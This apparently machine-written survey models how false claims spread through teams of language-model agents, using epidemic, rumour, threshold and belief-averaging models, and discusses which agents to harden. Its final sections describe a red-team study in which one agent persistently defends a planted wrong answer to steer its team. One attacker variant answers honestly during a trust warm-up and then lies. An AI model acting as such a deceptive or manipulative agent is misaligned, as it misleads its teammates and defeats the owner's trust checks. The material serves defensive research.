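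R can also understate how far a claim spreads. In a one-way pipeline, where each agent writes only to the next, a claim can never return to an agent it has passed, so every eigenvalue of K is 0 and R is 0. But if each step passes the claim on with probability 0.9, a claim that starts at the first agent reaches the tenth 39% of the time. For a pipeline, the probability that a claim reaches each agent along its routes is therefore a better guide than R.

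Xie and colleagues had proposed a simpler threshold a few months earlier, in March 2026. Their R is βρ(A)/δ, where β is the chance that one carrier converts one reader in a round, ρ(A) is the network's largest eigenvalue and δ is the rate at which carriers drop the claim. Their model has no exposed or corrected state, but they fitted its rates to the behaviour of live teams into which they had planted an error. Across four team layouts, β was between 0.37 and 0.92 per channel and δ was between 0 and 0.025. At δ = 0.025, a carrier keeps the claim for 40 rounds on average. The decentralized team had the lowest β, but the error still reached 98% of its agents in the fitted model.

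These fits describe planted errors in a few frameworks, so the exact values may not hold for other teams. But if correction is this rare, R will be far above 1 in any team with loops, and removing a few channels will not bring it below 1. Raising γ would lower R more, because R is inversely proportional to γ.

### Enough neighbours to be accurate, few enough to be safe

An operator could lower R by cutting channels, but agents also use their channels to catch one another's mistakes. Niu and colleagues use this benefit to set a minimum number of neighbours. In their model, each agent receives one private signal and one signal from each neighbour, then goes with the majority. Each signal is independently correct with the same probability p. Adding neighbours then never lowers accuracy, but a neighbour that makes the number of signals even does not improve it, because it only creates ties.

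In their example there are 32 agents, p is 0.65 and the target accuracy is 0.90. An agent needs 17 signals, including its own, to reach the target, so it needs at least 16 neighbours. A network's largest eigenvalue is at least its mean degree, so it is at least 16 in any network that meets the target. If a carrier causes 0.12 exposures per channel, R is at least 0.12 × 16 × q, or 1.92q. R is lowest when every agent has exactly 16 neighbours, because variation in the number of neighbours only raises it.

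| Susceptibility q | R with 16 neighbours each | Networks that are both accurate and safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | Any in which every agent has at least 16 neighbours |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | With equal degrees, 16 to 24 neighbours each |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

Above q = 0.52, rewiring cannot help, and the operator has to make the agents less susceptible. At q = 2/3, an efficacy of about 0.22 across all agents would be enough, which is less than the 0.29 that a forewarning achieved with Llama-3.1-8B.

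The weak point is the assumption that signals are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors coincided so often that the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the panel did no better than its best member. Kohli calculates the effective number of votes as n/(1 + (n − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, here 0.39. At that correlation, seventeen signals are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise the number above 2.6. Even three independent signals at p = 0.65 give a correct majority only 72% of the time. On those figures, agents could never reach 0.90 by adding neighbours, so no network would be acceptable, however resistant the agents were.

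*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of large committees. If each agent is right 80% of the time and errors are as correlated as those measured between open models of different families, even an infinitely large majority vote would be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time. That is 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate. Teams that run on a single underlying model probably do worse than these mixed committees.

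The lower limit is thus less secure than the upper one. The two halves of the model also make different assumptions about how agents respond to messages. In the reliability half, one wrong message among seventeen signals rarely changes the outcome, whereas in the contagion half a single message converts an agent with probability q. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the two calculations are separate and that their simulations never generate the votes.

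### When each sender has a fixed message budget

So far, each extra channel has added exposure. Suppose instead that a carrier can cause only b exposures in total and divides them equally among the agents it writes to. Then R = qb, whatever the network looks like. A carrier with two readers gives each of them b/2 exposures and a carrier with forty gives each b/40, but both produce qb new carriers on average. This holds because each column of the matrix of divided exposures adds up to b, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue is b. The result requires only that every agent writes to someone and that all agents are equally susceptible.

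Physicists already knew this result in another form. Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) showed in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* that if an infected node contacts one neighbour per time step, the threshold depends only on the rates of infection and recovery. They also tested intermediate numbers of contacts on a network of 3,618 airports. When each node made few contacts per step, infections stayed moderate even at high infection rates. At around 1,000 contacts, the outcome resembled one in which every node contacts all its neighbours.

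The right assumption depends on how the agents communicate. When an agent posts to a shared channel, or its report goes into every colleague's context, another reader takes no extra work from the sender, and each reader gets the full message. Exposure per channel then stays constant, so density matters. An agent that holds separate conversations under a message cap is closer to the fixed-budget assumption. Most team frameworks pass along whole outputs, so it is probably safer to assume by default that each new channel adds risk.

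Niu and colleagues checked both cases with 21,000 simulated outbreaks on networks of 32 agents. Every agent in a network had the same degree, which ranged from 8 to 30 across networks. Events occurred at random times according to the model's rates. The researchers ran 500 outbreaks for each combination of degree, susceptibility and budget rule, and counted an outbreak as a cascade if at least seven agents became carriers.

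With constant exposure per channel and q = 1/3, cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 neighbours (R = 0.64) and 19.6% at 30 neighbours (R = 1.20). With q = 2/3, those shares rose to 26.6% and 58.4%. Under a fixed budget of 1.8 exposures, R at q = 2/3 stayed at 1.2 for every degree, but the share of runs with cascades still ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. A network's shape therefore affects how often outbreaks grow large even when it does not affect the threshold. The threshold is not sharp at this network size, since some cascades occurred with R below 1 and most outbreaks died out with R just above 1. These runs test the mathematics only under its own assumptions. They also cannot show whether protecting hubs works, because every agent had the same degree.

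### An experiment with grok-4.3, and the number it did not measure

Where a team falls in the table above depends on q. Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real model, xAI's grok-4.3. They gave six copies of it 36 invented tasks, each with two possible answers, and connected the copies in three ways: a ring where each agent has two neighbours, a denser network where each has four, and a complete network where each has five. They planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

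On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted the answer when two were exposed to it, 1.333 when four were and 1.667 when five were. One third of the exposed neighbours adopted it each time, so the increase came entirely from exposing more agents.

That constant adoption rate of one third follows from the design. Each agent had a private source labelled with a reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, with one agent in six at each value. A false report from a peer always carried the label 0.80. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 followed the source with the higher label and answered "unsure" when the labels were equal. Two of the six labels are below 0.80, so two agents in six adopted the false answer. If the researchers had labelled the peer reports 0.85, four of the six labels would have been lower, and the same behaviour would have produced an adoption rate of two thirds.

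The experiment shows that grok-4.3 can compare two numbers and follow a rule, and that the network code delivers messages correctly. It does not measure how readily the model believes an unlabeled message from a colleague, which is the quantity the theory depends on. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a controlled instruction-following test.

The same design explains a plateau in the longer runs. In 12 tasks, the researchers let the false answer spread until it stopped, and it reached 20% of the other agents on the ring and 33.3% on both denser networks. Only agents with labels below 0.80 could adopt it. Four neighbours per agent were enough for the answer to reach all of them, so a fifth neighbour could not spread it further.

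Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured natural susceptibility in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then again after hearing that other models disagreed. One wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 36.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 42.5% on SimpleQA, which tests isolated facts. As values of q, these rates range from below the lowest case in the table to slightly above the middle one. This comparison is loose because the models answered immediately and never passed anything on, and because lucky guesses inflate the figures on the multiple-choice sets.

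When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the share of MMLU answers that switched to it ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models. A single q therefore describes a mixed team poorly, and the version of K with a separate q for each agent is the better choice.

These data also test the assumption that each carrier's attempt is independent of the others. If one wrong peer overturns 11.2% of answers, four independent attempts should overturn 38%, but Hussain and Nielbo found 22.8%. Independence would give 84% on GPQA and 89% on SimpleQA, but they found 54.8% and 71.0%. Some answers are easier to overturn than others, and repeated attempts mostly change those. The independence assumption barely affects the threshold, because few agents hear from more than one carrier early in an outbreak, but it will tend to make the model overestimate the outbreak's eventual size.

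Hardening also affects the reliability limit. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, which prompts the model to reflect on its answer, raised the share of correct answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 points. However, it lowered the share of wrong answers that models corrected after hearing from correct peers by 15.3 points. Every method that demanded an immediate answer fell on the same trade-off line between these two measures. Letting a model reason step by step first improved both (by 7.2 and 9.6 points) on MMLU subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves. An operator who lowers q with a warning may therefore also make agents less receptive to correction from their neighbours, an effect the epidemic model does not include.

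### Which agent to harden

Niu and colleagues leave the division of a limited checking budget among agents to later work, but K already contains most of the answer. Suppose hardening lowers the susceptibility of agent i by a small fraction ε, which shrinks row i of K by the same fraction. Let w be the right leading eigenvector (K w = R w) and y the left one (y K = R y). If we write down the equation for the changed K, multiply it by y from the left and drop products of two small changes, we get:

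fall in R, as a fraction = ε × y_i w_i / (sum of y_k w_k over all agents)

The entry w_i is proportional to how often agent i becomes a carrier once the outbreak has settled into a steady pattern, and y_i is proportional to how much further spread agent i eventually causes as a carrier. An agent contributes to R if it both catches claims and passes them on. The products y_i w_i sum to 1 over all agents, so each product is the fraction of R attributable to that agent.

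Restrepo, Ott and Hunt (2006), in *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links*, derived the same product for removing a node from any network. Vizi and Korir (2025), in *Eigenvector-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Contact Patterns in Epidemic Modeling*, used the two eigenvectors to find which contacts between groups contribute most to a disease's reproduction number.

A star network with one hub and nine leaves has a largest eigenvalue of √9 = 3. With the earlier values of 0.8 exposures per channel and a susceptibility of 0.5, R = 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2. The leading eigenvector has the value 3 for the hub and 1 for each leaf. Since the channels run both ways, the left and right eigenvectors are the same, and the product of their entries is 9 for the hub and 1 for each leaf. These products sum to 18, so the hub accounts for half of R and each leaf for one eighteenth.

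The rule is accurate only for small changes. For the star, the exact formula R = 0.8 × √(hub's q × sum of the leaves' q) gives the following results.

| Change | R |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Halve the hub's susceptibility | 0.85 |
| Make two leaves fully immune | 1.06 |
| Make three leaves fully immune | 0.98 |
| Halve the susceptibility of six leaves | 0.98 |
| Halve the susceptibility of all nine leaves | 0.85 |

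Applying a half-effective measure to the hub works as well as applying it to all nine leaves, and better than fully protecting three leaves. The eigenvector rule predicts that the hub measure will cut the value by a quarter, to 0.90, which somewhat underestimates the benefit.

Halving the time the hub spends as a carrier would also lower R to exactly 0.85, because scaling an agent's row and scaling its column have the same effect on the eigenvalue. By this measure, checking the hub's outgoing messages and correcting it sooner is as useful as making the hub harder to fool. The two approaches differ when the claim starts at the hub, because the hub's susceptibility no longer matters then.

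The star's R of 1.2 is the geometric mean of the 3.6 leaves the hub converts and the 0.4 hubs each leaf converts, so the claim can keep circulating only if agents relapse, as with the coordinator and its 100 specialists. Without relapse, the benefit of hardening the hub is that it halves the chance that a claim starting at a leaf spreads beyond that leaf.

For larger budgets, *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) studies a related problem in which agents average their neighbours' opinions and an operator pays for reliable correctors that pull individual agents toward the truth. Placing the correctors one at a time, each where it removed the most error per dollar, worked better than placing them at the agents with the highest degree. Whether to buy a few strong correctors or many medium ones depended on the task. When Alibaba's Qwen3 models checked facts and mathematics, the gains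 in quality shrank as model size increased, which favours many medium correctors. The gains grew with size when the task was tracing what a piece of code does, which can favour a few strong ones.

### Agents that read from many and agents that write to many

The two eigenvectors differ when channels run one way. If the connections are otherwise random, Restrepo and colleagues show that w is roughly proportional to in-degree and y to out-degree, so an agent's share of R is roughly proportional to in-degree × out-degree. An agent that reads 200 others and writes to none is likely to become a carrier, but hardening it leaves R unchanged because its out-degree is 0. Hardening an agent that writes to 200 others and reads none also leaves R unchanged, because no other agent can convert it.

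Tanimoto (2011) derives the matching threshold in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* as the mean out-degree divided by the mean of in-degree × out-degree. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* also emphasizes the correlation between the two degrees.

In the earlier network of 1,000 agents, 50 hubs have degree 40 and the others have degree 4. If each hub reads from 40 agents and writes to 40, the mean product is 95.2 and the threshold for the spreading rate is 0.061, as before. If instead 50 agents read from 40 and write to 4, and a different 50 read from 4 and write to 40, the number of channels stays the same, but the mean product falls to 30.4 and the threshold rises to 0.19. Separating the agents that gather information from those that broadcast it therefore roughly triples the spreading rate a claim needs to invade this network.

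The product of a node's in-degree and out-degree is only a rough guide to its effect on the largest eigenvalue. In a directed network of 64,385 email addresses at Kiel University, Restrepo and colleagues found many nodes with a product between 1 and 5 that had a far greater effect than some nodes with a product around 10,000, presumably because of where their few channels lay in the network. Removing nodes in order of eigenvector score lowered the eigenvalue much faster than removing them by degree, so an operator with full message logs has good reason to compute the eigenvectors.

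Under a fixed message budget, the ranking changes again. Every carrier then produces the same number of new carriers, so all entries of the left eigenvector are equal, and an agent's share of R depends on how often claims reach it but not on its out-degree. In a network where all channels run both ways, that share is proportional to the agent's degree instead of the square of its degree. The 50 hubs of the 1,000-agent network account for about 84% of R under constant exposure per channel but only 34% under a fixed budget, so targeting them helps much less when the budget is fixed.

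R also measures only spread, and some agents matter for other reasons. An agent that reads every colleague's work and writes the final report for a client has an out-degree of 0 within the team, so the eigenvector rule ranks it last for hardening, even though its mistakes are the ones the client sees. An agent that searches the web for the whole team may read no colleague's work, yet it controls which outside claims get in. The left eigenvector alone is the better guide to guarding such entry points, because it scores how much spread a carrier goes on to cause.

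## Models in which beliefs do not spread like a disease

The epidemic models assume that each carrier has an independent chance of converting a neighbour, and that a carrier stops spreading the claim at a rate that does not depend on what its neighbours know. Rumour models change the assumption about stopping, and threshold models change the assumption about converting. Opinion-averaging models replace carriers with agents that each have a degree of belief between 0 and 1. All three alternatives change the advice about which agents to harden, and some reverse it.

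### Rumours that stop when they become old news

In the 1960s, Daley and Kendall modelled a rumour as something people tell only while it is news. A spreader passes it on until they meet someone who already knows it. If that person is also a spreader, both stop. In the variant that Maki and Thompson published in 1973, only the spreader who started the conversation stops. Someone who has stopped is called a "stifler". Stiflers are silent like recovered agents, but they may still believe the rumour and act on it.

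Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, combined these rules with the SIR model. In a network where every agent has k channels, the share of carriers i changes as follows:

di/dt = β k s i − a k i (i + c) − γ i

Here s is the share of agents that have not heard the claim, and c is the share that have stopped spreading it. A carrier converts a given neighbour at rate β and stops on its own at rate γ, a process Nekovee and colleagues call forgetting. The new term contains a, the rate at which contact with an agent that already knows the claim makes the carrier stop spreading it. Setting a to 0 gives back the SIR model.

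Without forgetting, a rumour has no threshold. At the start almost nobody knows the claim, so i + c is close to 0 and nothing silences the first carriers. The claim then grows for any β above 0. The share z that eventually hears it satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−mz), where m = (β + a)k / (γ + a k)

If contact turns agents into spreaders at the same rate as it stops existing spreaders, and nobody forgets, m is 2 and the rumour eventually reaches 80% of agents (z). Halving every agent's chance of adoption lowers z to 58%, and cutting that chance by nine tenths still leaves it at 18%. In this model, making agents less likely to adopt a rumour therefore limits its spread but does not prevent it.

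Forgetting restores the threshold, so the rumour spreads only if βk/γ is above 1, as in the SIR model. The silencing rate a does not affect this threshold, but it does affect the final reach. At R = 3, silencing at the same rate as conversion lowers the reach from 94% in the SIR model to 58%.

The equations also imply that immune agents should reply to false claims rather than ignore them. Nekovee and colleagues list learning that a rumour is false as one reason spreaders stop passing it on. Suppose nobody forgets and a share v of the agents tells every carrier that the claim is wrong. The number of carriers then grows only while β(1 − v) is larger than a v, so if β equals a, the claim cannot spread once half the agents reply. If the immune agents ignore the message instead, the rumour can still spread in a well-mixed population unless every agent is immune. The budgeting agent in the heat-pump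 team was right to tell the coordinator that 400,000 looked wrong, although this did not stop the coordinator from repeating the figure.

In these models, hubs speed up a rumour's early spread but can reduce how many nodes it finally reaches. Nekovee and colleagues compared a scale-free network with an even random one, each with a million nodes and a mean degree of 7. When nodes stopped spreading the rumour only by forgetting, it spread faster and further on the scale-free network, and took nearly twice as long to reach half the nodes on the even one. When nodes stopped only through contact with others who knew the rumour, it again started faster on the scale-free network but reached fewer nodes in the end. Hubs hear the rumour early and pass it on widely, but they soon meet others who know it and stop spreading it, which blocks the routes through them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks*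 attributes this contrast with SIR to the fact that stopping a spreader takes two individuals.

Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno (2011), in *Absence of influential spreaders in rumor dynamics*, tested whether a rumour's starting point affects how far it spreads. They used four real networks, including email accounts at a Spanish university and 87,569 Twitter users, and started rumours at least a hundred times from each node. The rumours' final reach was almost the same wherever they began. Core nodes, which Kitsak and colleagues had found to be the starting points from which a disease spreads furthest, were among the first to stop spreading the rumour and acted as firewalls.

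Taken literally, this result removes the reason to guard well-connected agents as possible sources. It does not show that hardening them is useless, because Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno immunized nobody, and a hub that rejects a claim from the outset and tells its neighbours so blocks the claim better than one that spreads it first. The result also depends on the model's assumptions. When *Emergence of influential spreaders in modified rumor models* (2012) lets some individuals be inactive, influential spreaders reappear, which matches observations of online social networks better.

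The rumour models probably describe few agent teams as they stand. If an agent's workflow sends its report to a fixed list of readers, the report goes out whether or not they already have the claim. Silencing does occur in gossip protocols, which computers use to copy data to one another, and Nekovee and colleagues mention these protocols as an application. An operator could add the same rule to a team by having each agent drop any message that its reader has already received or refuted.

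### Claims that need several carriers

In a threshold model, an agent adopts a claim only when enough of its contacts have done so. Granovetter proposed the idea in 1978 to explain collective behaviour such as riots, and Watts applied it to networks in 2002, with each node adopting once a fixed fraction of its neighbours has. Centola and Macy later used the term complex contagion for anything that needs reinforcement from several contacts to spread. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) define it as a process in which reinforcement from multiple sources makes people more likely to adopt a behaviour. Diseases and rumours are simple contagions, because one contact can be enough to pass them on.

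Suppose each agent in the earlier network of 1,000 adopts a claim once a fifth of its contacts carry it. An ordinary agent, with four channels, adopts the claim as soon as one contact does, but a hub with 40 channels needs eight. Watts's condition for a claim to spread from a single agent uses the same formula for R, except that T is 1 for agents that one carrier can convert and 0 for all others. The ordinary agents contribute 11,400 to the sum and the hubs contribute nothing, so R is 11,400/5,800, or 1.97.

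The claim spreads widely. Even with all 50 hubs hardened, R is 1.97 and about 98% of the ordinary agents would adopt the claim. To bring R below 1, the operator would have to harden 467 ordinary agents, whereas hardening 39 hubs was enough in the epidemic calculation. The outcome also depends heavily on the threshold. If agents need 30% of their contacts to hold the claim before they adopt it, instead of 20%, no agent in this network adopts from one carrier, so a claim that starts with a single agent does not spread.

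Single links between groups also matter less. In the earlier example of two teams joined by one liaison agent, hardening the liaison was the best protection against a simple contagion. If an agent adopts a claim only when at least two of its contacts carry it, the liaison never adopts the claim because it has only one contact in the affected team, so hardening it has no effect.

Clusters matter more when an agent needs to hear a claim from several others before adopting it, because agents that share neighbours can reinforce one another. Suppose each agent in a ring exchanges messages with the two nearest agents on either side, and adopts a claim once two of its neighbours carry it. Two adjacent carriers convert the next agent along, which helps convert the one after it, until the claim has gone all the way around. In a random network with the same number of channels, two carriers rarely share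 a neighbour, so the claim usually stalls. On the ring, however, one hardened agent on each side of the outbreak is enough to stop it, because the agent beyond sees only one carrier. In a simple contagion, where one carrier is enough, the claim would still reach that agent, so stopping it would take two hardened agents on each side.

### How language models respond to several peers

Researchers can test which of these rules fits agents by asking a model the same question many times and varying the number of peers that endorse the claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a small Qwen model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would adopt the forecast. The curve was S-shaped, as in a complex contagion, with little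 adoption when few peers had accepted the forecast and a steep rise around a threshold.

The threshold depended on the claim, the source and the agent's instructions. Agents adopted a plausible forecast after three endorsements from expert peers, but needed more than nine from unreliable ones. Agents instructed to be credulous adopted even implausible forecasts after a single endorsement. Agents instructed to be highly sceptical never adopted any forecast, so they resisted false claims but also rejected reasonable ones.

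Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 such agents on networks and let them respond to their neighbours. For claims near the tipping point, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing them on clustered networks, compared with 43% on nearly random networks with the same number of channels. Banerjee and Moghaddas also added agents that never give up the claim, increasing their number until the whole group believed it. When they then removed all of these agents, the group kept believing the claim. If this holds for other models, correcting the persistent source after a claim has spread will not be enough, and correcting carriers one at a time may fail because their neighbours convert them back.

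Clustering does not always increase adoption. In a similar test with 16 agents, *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that clustered networks led to more adoption than random ones in one of five runs, made no difference in another and led to less in three. In one of those three, the clustered network was ahead after the first round, but agents at the edge of the group declined, so those further out never heard of the behaviour. The experiments are compatible because, as Banerjee and Moghaddas note, clustering helps only when adoption is very rare without reinforcement and almost certain with it. In that run, only half of the agents that heard of the behaviour took it up.

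Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested how an agent's number of contacts affects whether it shares a post. They told Mistral 7B, a small open model, to act as a social media user who wants to maximize engagement, and asked whether it would share a political post that m of its k contacts had shared. They asked 200 times for each combination of m and k, using 147 values of k up to 155.

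Hubs needed more sharing contacts than ordinary agents did before they were likely to share a post, but a smaller fraction of their contacts. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of 100 contacts share it, the same fraction, shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven contacts (28% to 34%) had shared it. Agents with 152 contacts reached that point at about 12 to 18 contacts (8% to 12%).

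The case for hardening hubs still partly holds in these models. While a claim is rare, one or two carriers will hardly ever convert a hub. Once about a tenth of the agents carry it, hubs convert well before agents with 20 contacts and can then help convert the rest. In simulations with a live model at each of 1,000 nodes, cascades started more easily on networks with hubs. For a post to reach half the network, between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents had to share it at the outset on the network with hubs, compared with between 5.9% and 20.6% on an even network with a mean degree of 5.

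Spread also depended on a post's content. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was a statement in favour of gun rights, but at most 23% of the time if it was any of the other three posts. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post had to start with about 1.6% of agents to reach 73% of the network. Even among copies of one model, a claim that agents find agreeable may spread like a disease while another needs reinforcement. These agents were choosing what to share, and the posts were opinions, so the results provide little evidence about the adoption of false facts.

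A study by Feng, Hitz and colleagues, of the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest (*npj Complexity*, 6 November 2026), suggests that language models need less reinforcement than people do. According to a Russian news report, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), the researchers gave five language models the same tasks that people had completed in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people had judged energy policies after learning what share of others supported them. In the other, 284 people had decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their acquaintances used. In general, the models needed to see fewer supporters or users than the people did before going along with them.

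The researchers then simulated adoption on 18 networks of friendships among American teenagers, replacing a growing share of the people with artificial agents. Across 155,520 simulations, adoption was wider when there were more agents, and even a fairly small share of agents had a visible effect. The agents answered structured questions and never interacted with users, so the simulations show what could happen if agents behaved the same way in a real network.

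Some evidence counts against thresholds. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one wrong peer overturned at least about half as many correct answers as four did. If agents needed reinforcement, the first peer would have had little effect. The experiment's averages probably combine very different thresholds across models and questions, so operators would do best to measure how their own agents respond to one, two and several carriers. If one is often enough, hardening hubs is good advice. If it takes several, hardening agents in the cluster where the claim starts will protect their neighbours too, since an agent that needs two carriers is safe once all but one of its contacts are hardened.

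### Beliefs as weighted averages

An agent can also partly believe a claim. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which two social scientists developed in 1990 to describe how people revise opinions in a group, gives each agent a belief between 0 and 1. Shirzadi and colleagues class it as a continuous model of opinion, unlike discrete models such as SIR. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, March 2026) applied it to teams of language-model agents.

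In each round, every agent forms a weighted average of its initial belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it reads from:

new belief = g × initial belief + (1 − g) × [h × current belief + (1 − h) × average belief of peers]

The stubbornness g is the weight on the agent's initial belief, and h is its inertia, the weight it gives to its current belief over those of its peers. (Abedini and colleagues write g as γ and h as α, which have other meanings in the epidemic formulas.) The average over peers uses trust weights that add up to 1. After enough rounds, each agent settles at

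final belief = (1 − P) × initial belief + P × average final belief of peers

where P = (1 − g)(1 − h) / (1 − (1 − g)h). Abedini and colleagues call P the effective peer pull. An agent that divides its weight equally between its initial belief, its current belief and its peers has a peer pull of 0.5.

A fully agreeable agent has g = 0, so its peer pull is 1 and its initial belief eventually has no effect. One persistent source then brings every such agent it can reach to the source's own belief. Suppose the source holds a false claim with belief 1, and consider the agent with the lowest final belief. That belief is the average of its peers' beliefs, none of which is lower, so all its peers must have the same belief. The same argument applies to their peers, and eventually to an agent that reads the source, so the lowest belief must be 1.

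The herd immunity formula gives no protection in the averaging model. The formula works because, when R is below 1, carriers on average pass the claim to fewer than one other agent before dropping it, so a persistent source can sustain only a limited group of carriers around it. In the averaging model, the source can convert its readers gradually, because each repetition of the claim moves them a little and nothing moves them back.

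Hardening that only raises an agent's inertia, h, delays a false belief but does not prevent it. If an agreeable agent reads nothing but the source, its belief after t rounds is 1 − hᵗ. After five rounds, this is 97% with h = 0.5 and 41% with h = 0.9. With h = 0.9, the belief reaches 65% after ten rounds and takes 44 rounds to reach 99%. That delay may be enough for a short task. Lasting protection comes from a belief that the agent keeps returning to, or from an honest agent as persistent as the source, which leaves the other agents' beliefs somewhere between the two.

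### What the source's position is worth

If every honest agent is somewhat stubborn, the source no longer pulls every agent all the way to its own belief, and its position in the network determines how much it shifts the others' beliefs. Suppose there are six agents. One is a persistent source with belief 1, and the other five start at 0 and have a peer pull of 0.5. In a star with the source at the hub, each leaf reads only the source and settles at 0.5.

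If the source is a leaf, the honest hub reads five leaves and gives each a trust weight of 0.2. Let x be the hub's final belief. The four honest leaves settle at 0.5x, so

x = 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5x) = 0.1 + 0.2x

which gives x = 0.125 for the hub and 0.0625 for each honest leaf. When all six agents are connected and give the source the same weight of 0.2, every honest agent settles at 0.167. Abedini and colleagues measure the source's success by its share of the whole team's average belief, which includes the source itself.

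| Position of the source | Average belief of the five honest agents | Source's share of the team's average |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Any position, all connected | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.075 | 0.23 |

A source that persuaded nobody would still have a share of 0.17, because it is one of six agents. To supply more than half of the average, the source would need a trust weight above two thirds in the connected team. At a leaf, no weight would be enough. At the hub, it would need only a peer pull above 0.4 among the leaves.

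When agents trust all their peers equally, a larger team dilutes a source's influence unless the source is at the hub. As the team grows, the source's share of the average tends to 0 in the connected team and at a leaf, but to the peer pull P at the hub. With a peer pull of 0.5, a source at the hub therefore controls half of the average, however many leaves there are.

Giving the hub and the leaves separate values of P shows which agents to harden. The table lists the average belief of the five honest agents after the peer pull of some of them is cut from 0.5 to 0.25.

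| Agents hardened | Source at a leaf | Source at the hub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| The hub | 0.033 | 0.50 |
| All honest leaves | 0.044 | 0.25 |

When a false claim starts at a leaf, hardening the hub alone works better than hardening all four honest leaves, which agrees with targeted immunization. If the hub is the source, its resistance to peers protects no one, and only hardening the leaves or giving them another agent to read can help. An operator who hardens only the coordinator against persuasion is therefore still exposed if someone compromises it by other means.

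### A stubborn agent in live teams

Abedini and colleagues tested the model with teams of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They used six language models, 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. One agent received a randomly chosen wrong answer, with instructions to defend it as its own view and rebut the others. It could not rewrite the other agents' instructions or send messages out of turn. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network in which one provider configures its agent to steer a joint decision in the provider's favour.

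They first fitted the averaging rule to the probabilities that agents reported for each answer. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. When they fitted it only to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it still explained 77% to 97%. This is a weaker test than it seems, because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last few rounds similar to the ones before. The rule fitted worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model.

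The position of the source is a better test. Abedini and colleagues used only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, and measured how often the attacker turned an honest agent's initially correct answer into a wrong one by the last round. In teams of six, this attack success rate averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% when all agents were connected and 24% with the attacker at a leaf. The model predicts this order, which was the same across language-model families, though their overall vulnerability differed a lot. The rates are not comparable with the shares in the worked example, because they count changed answers instead of averaging beliefs.

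Increasing the team from four to eight agents generally lowered the attack success rate, but helped least against an attacker at the hub. Instructing honest agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive also lowered the rate for most models. Ministral-3-14B remained highly vulnerable, probably because it did not keep to the assigned traits.

### The cost of stubbornness, and trust as an alternative

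Stubborn agents also find it harder to agree. In a connected team whose members all have the same peer pull P, two honest agents keep 1 − P of their initial disagreement, because both are pulled towards the same average. At P = 0.5, half of the disagreement remains however long they talk, and at P = 0.25, three quarters remains. Only fully agreeable agents (P = 1) reach a consensus, and these are also the agents that a single source can capture.

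The loss is larger when one agent knows something that the others do not. The formulas are the same for a persistent liar and a persistent specialist who is right. An honest leaf with the correct answer moves the other five agents by 0.075 on average, and halving the hub's peer pull cuts that to 0.033, just as it does for a false claim. Hussain and Nielbo measured a similar trade-off, in which models that better resisted wrong peers also learned less from correct ones.

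Lowering trust in one agent avoids this drawback if the operator can tell which agent deserves less trust. In the connected team, cutting the weight on the source from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the honest agents' average belief from 0.17 to 0.05 without making them less open to each other. This doesn't help leaves that read only the hub, because each leaf's weights on its peers must add up to 1 and the hub is its only peer.

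Abedini and colleagues built such a defence by testing agents on questions whose answers the agent team's owner already knew. In the warm-up version, each agent answers ten questions in advance, and its trust score is its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. In the sparse version, all agents start at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. Each agent then receives messages labelled with their senders' scores, along with instructions to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.

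They also tried an attacker that answers correctly during the warm-up and starts lying afterwards. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over the three layouts and both sets of questions.

| Model | No defence | Sparse updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker adapts | Both defences, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
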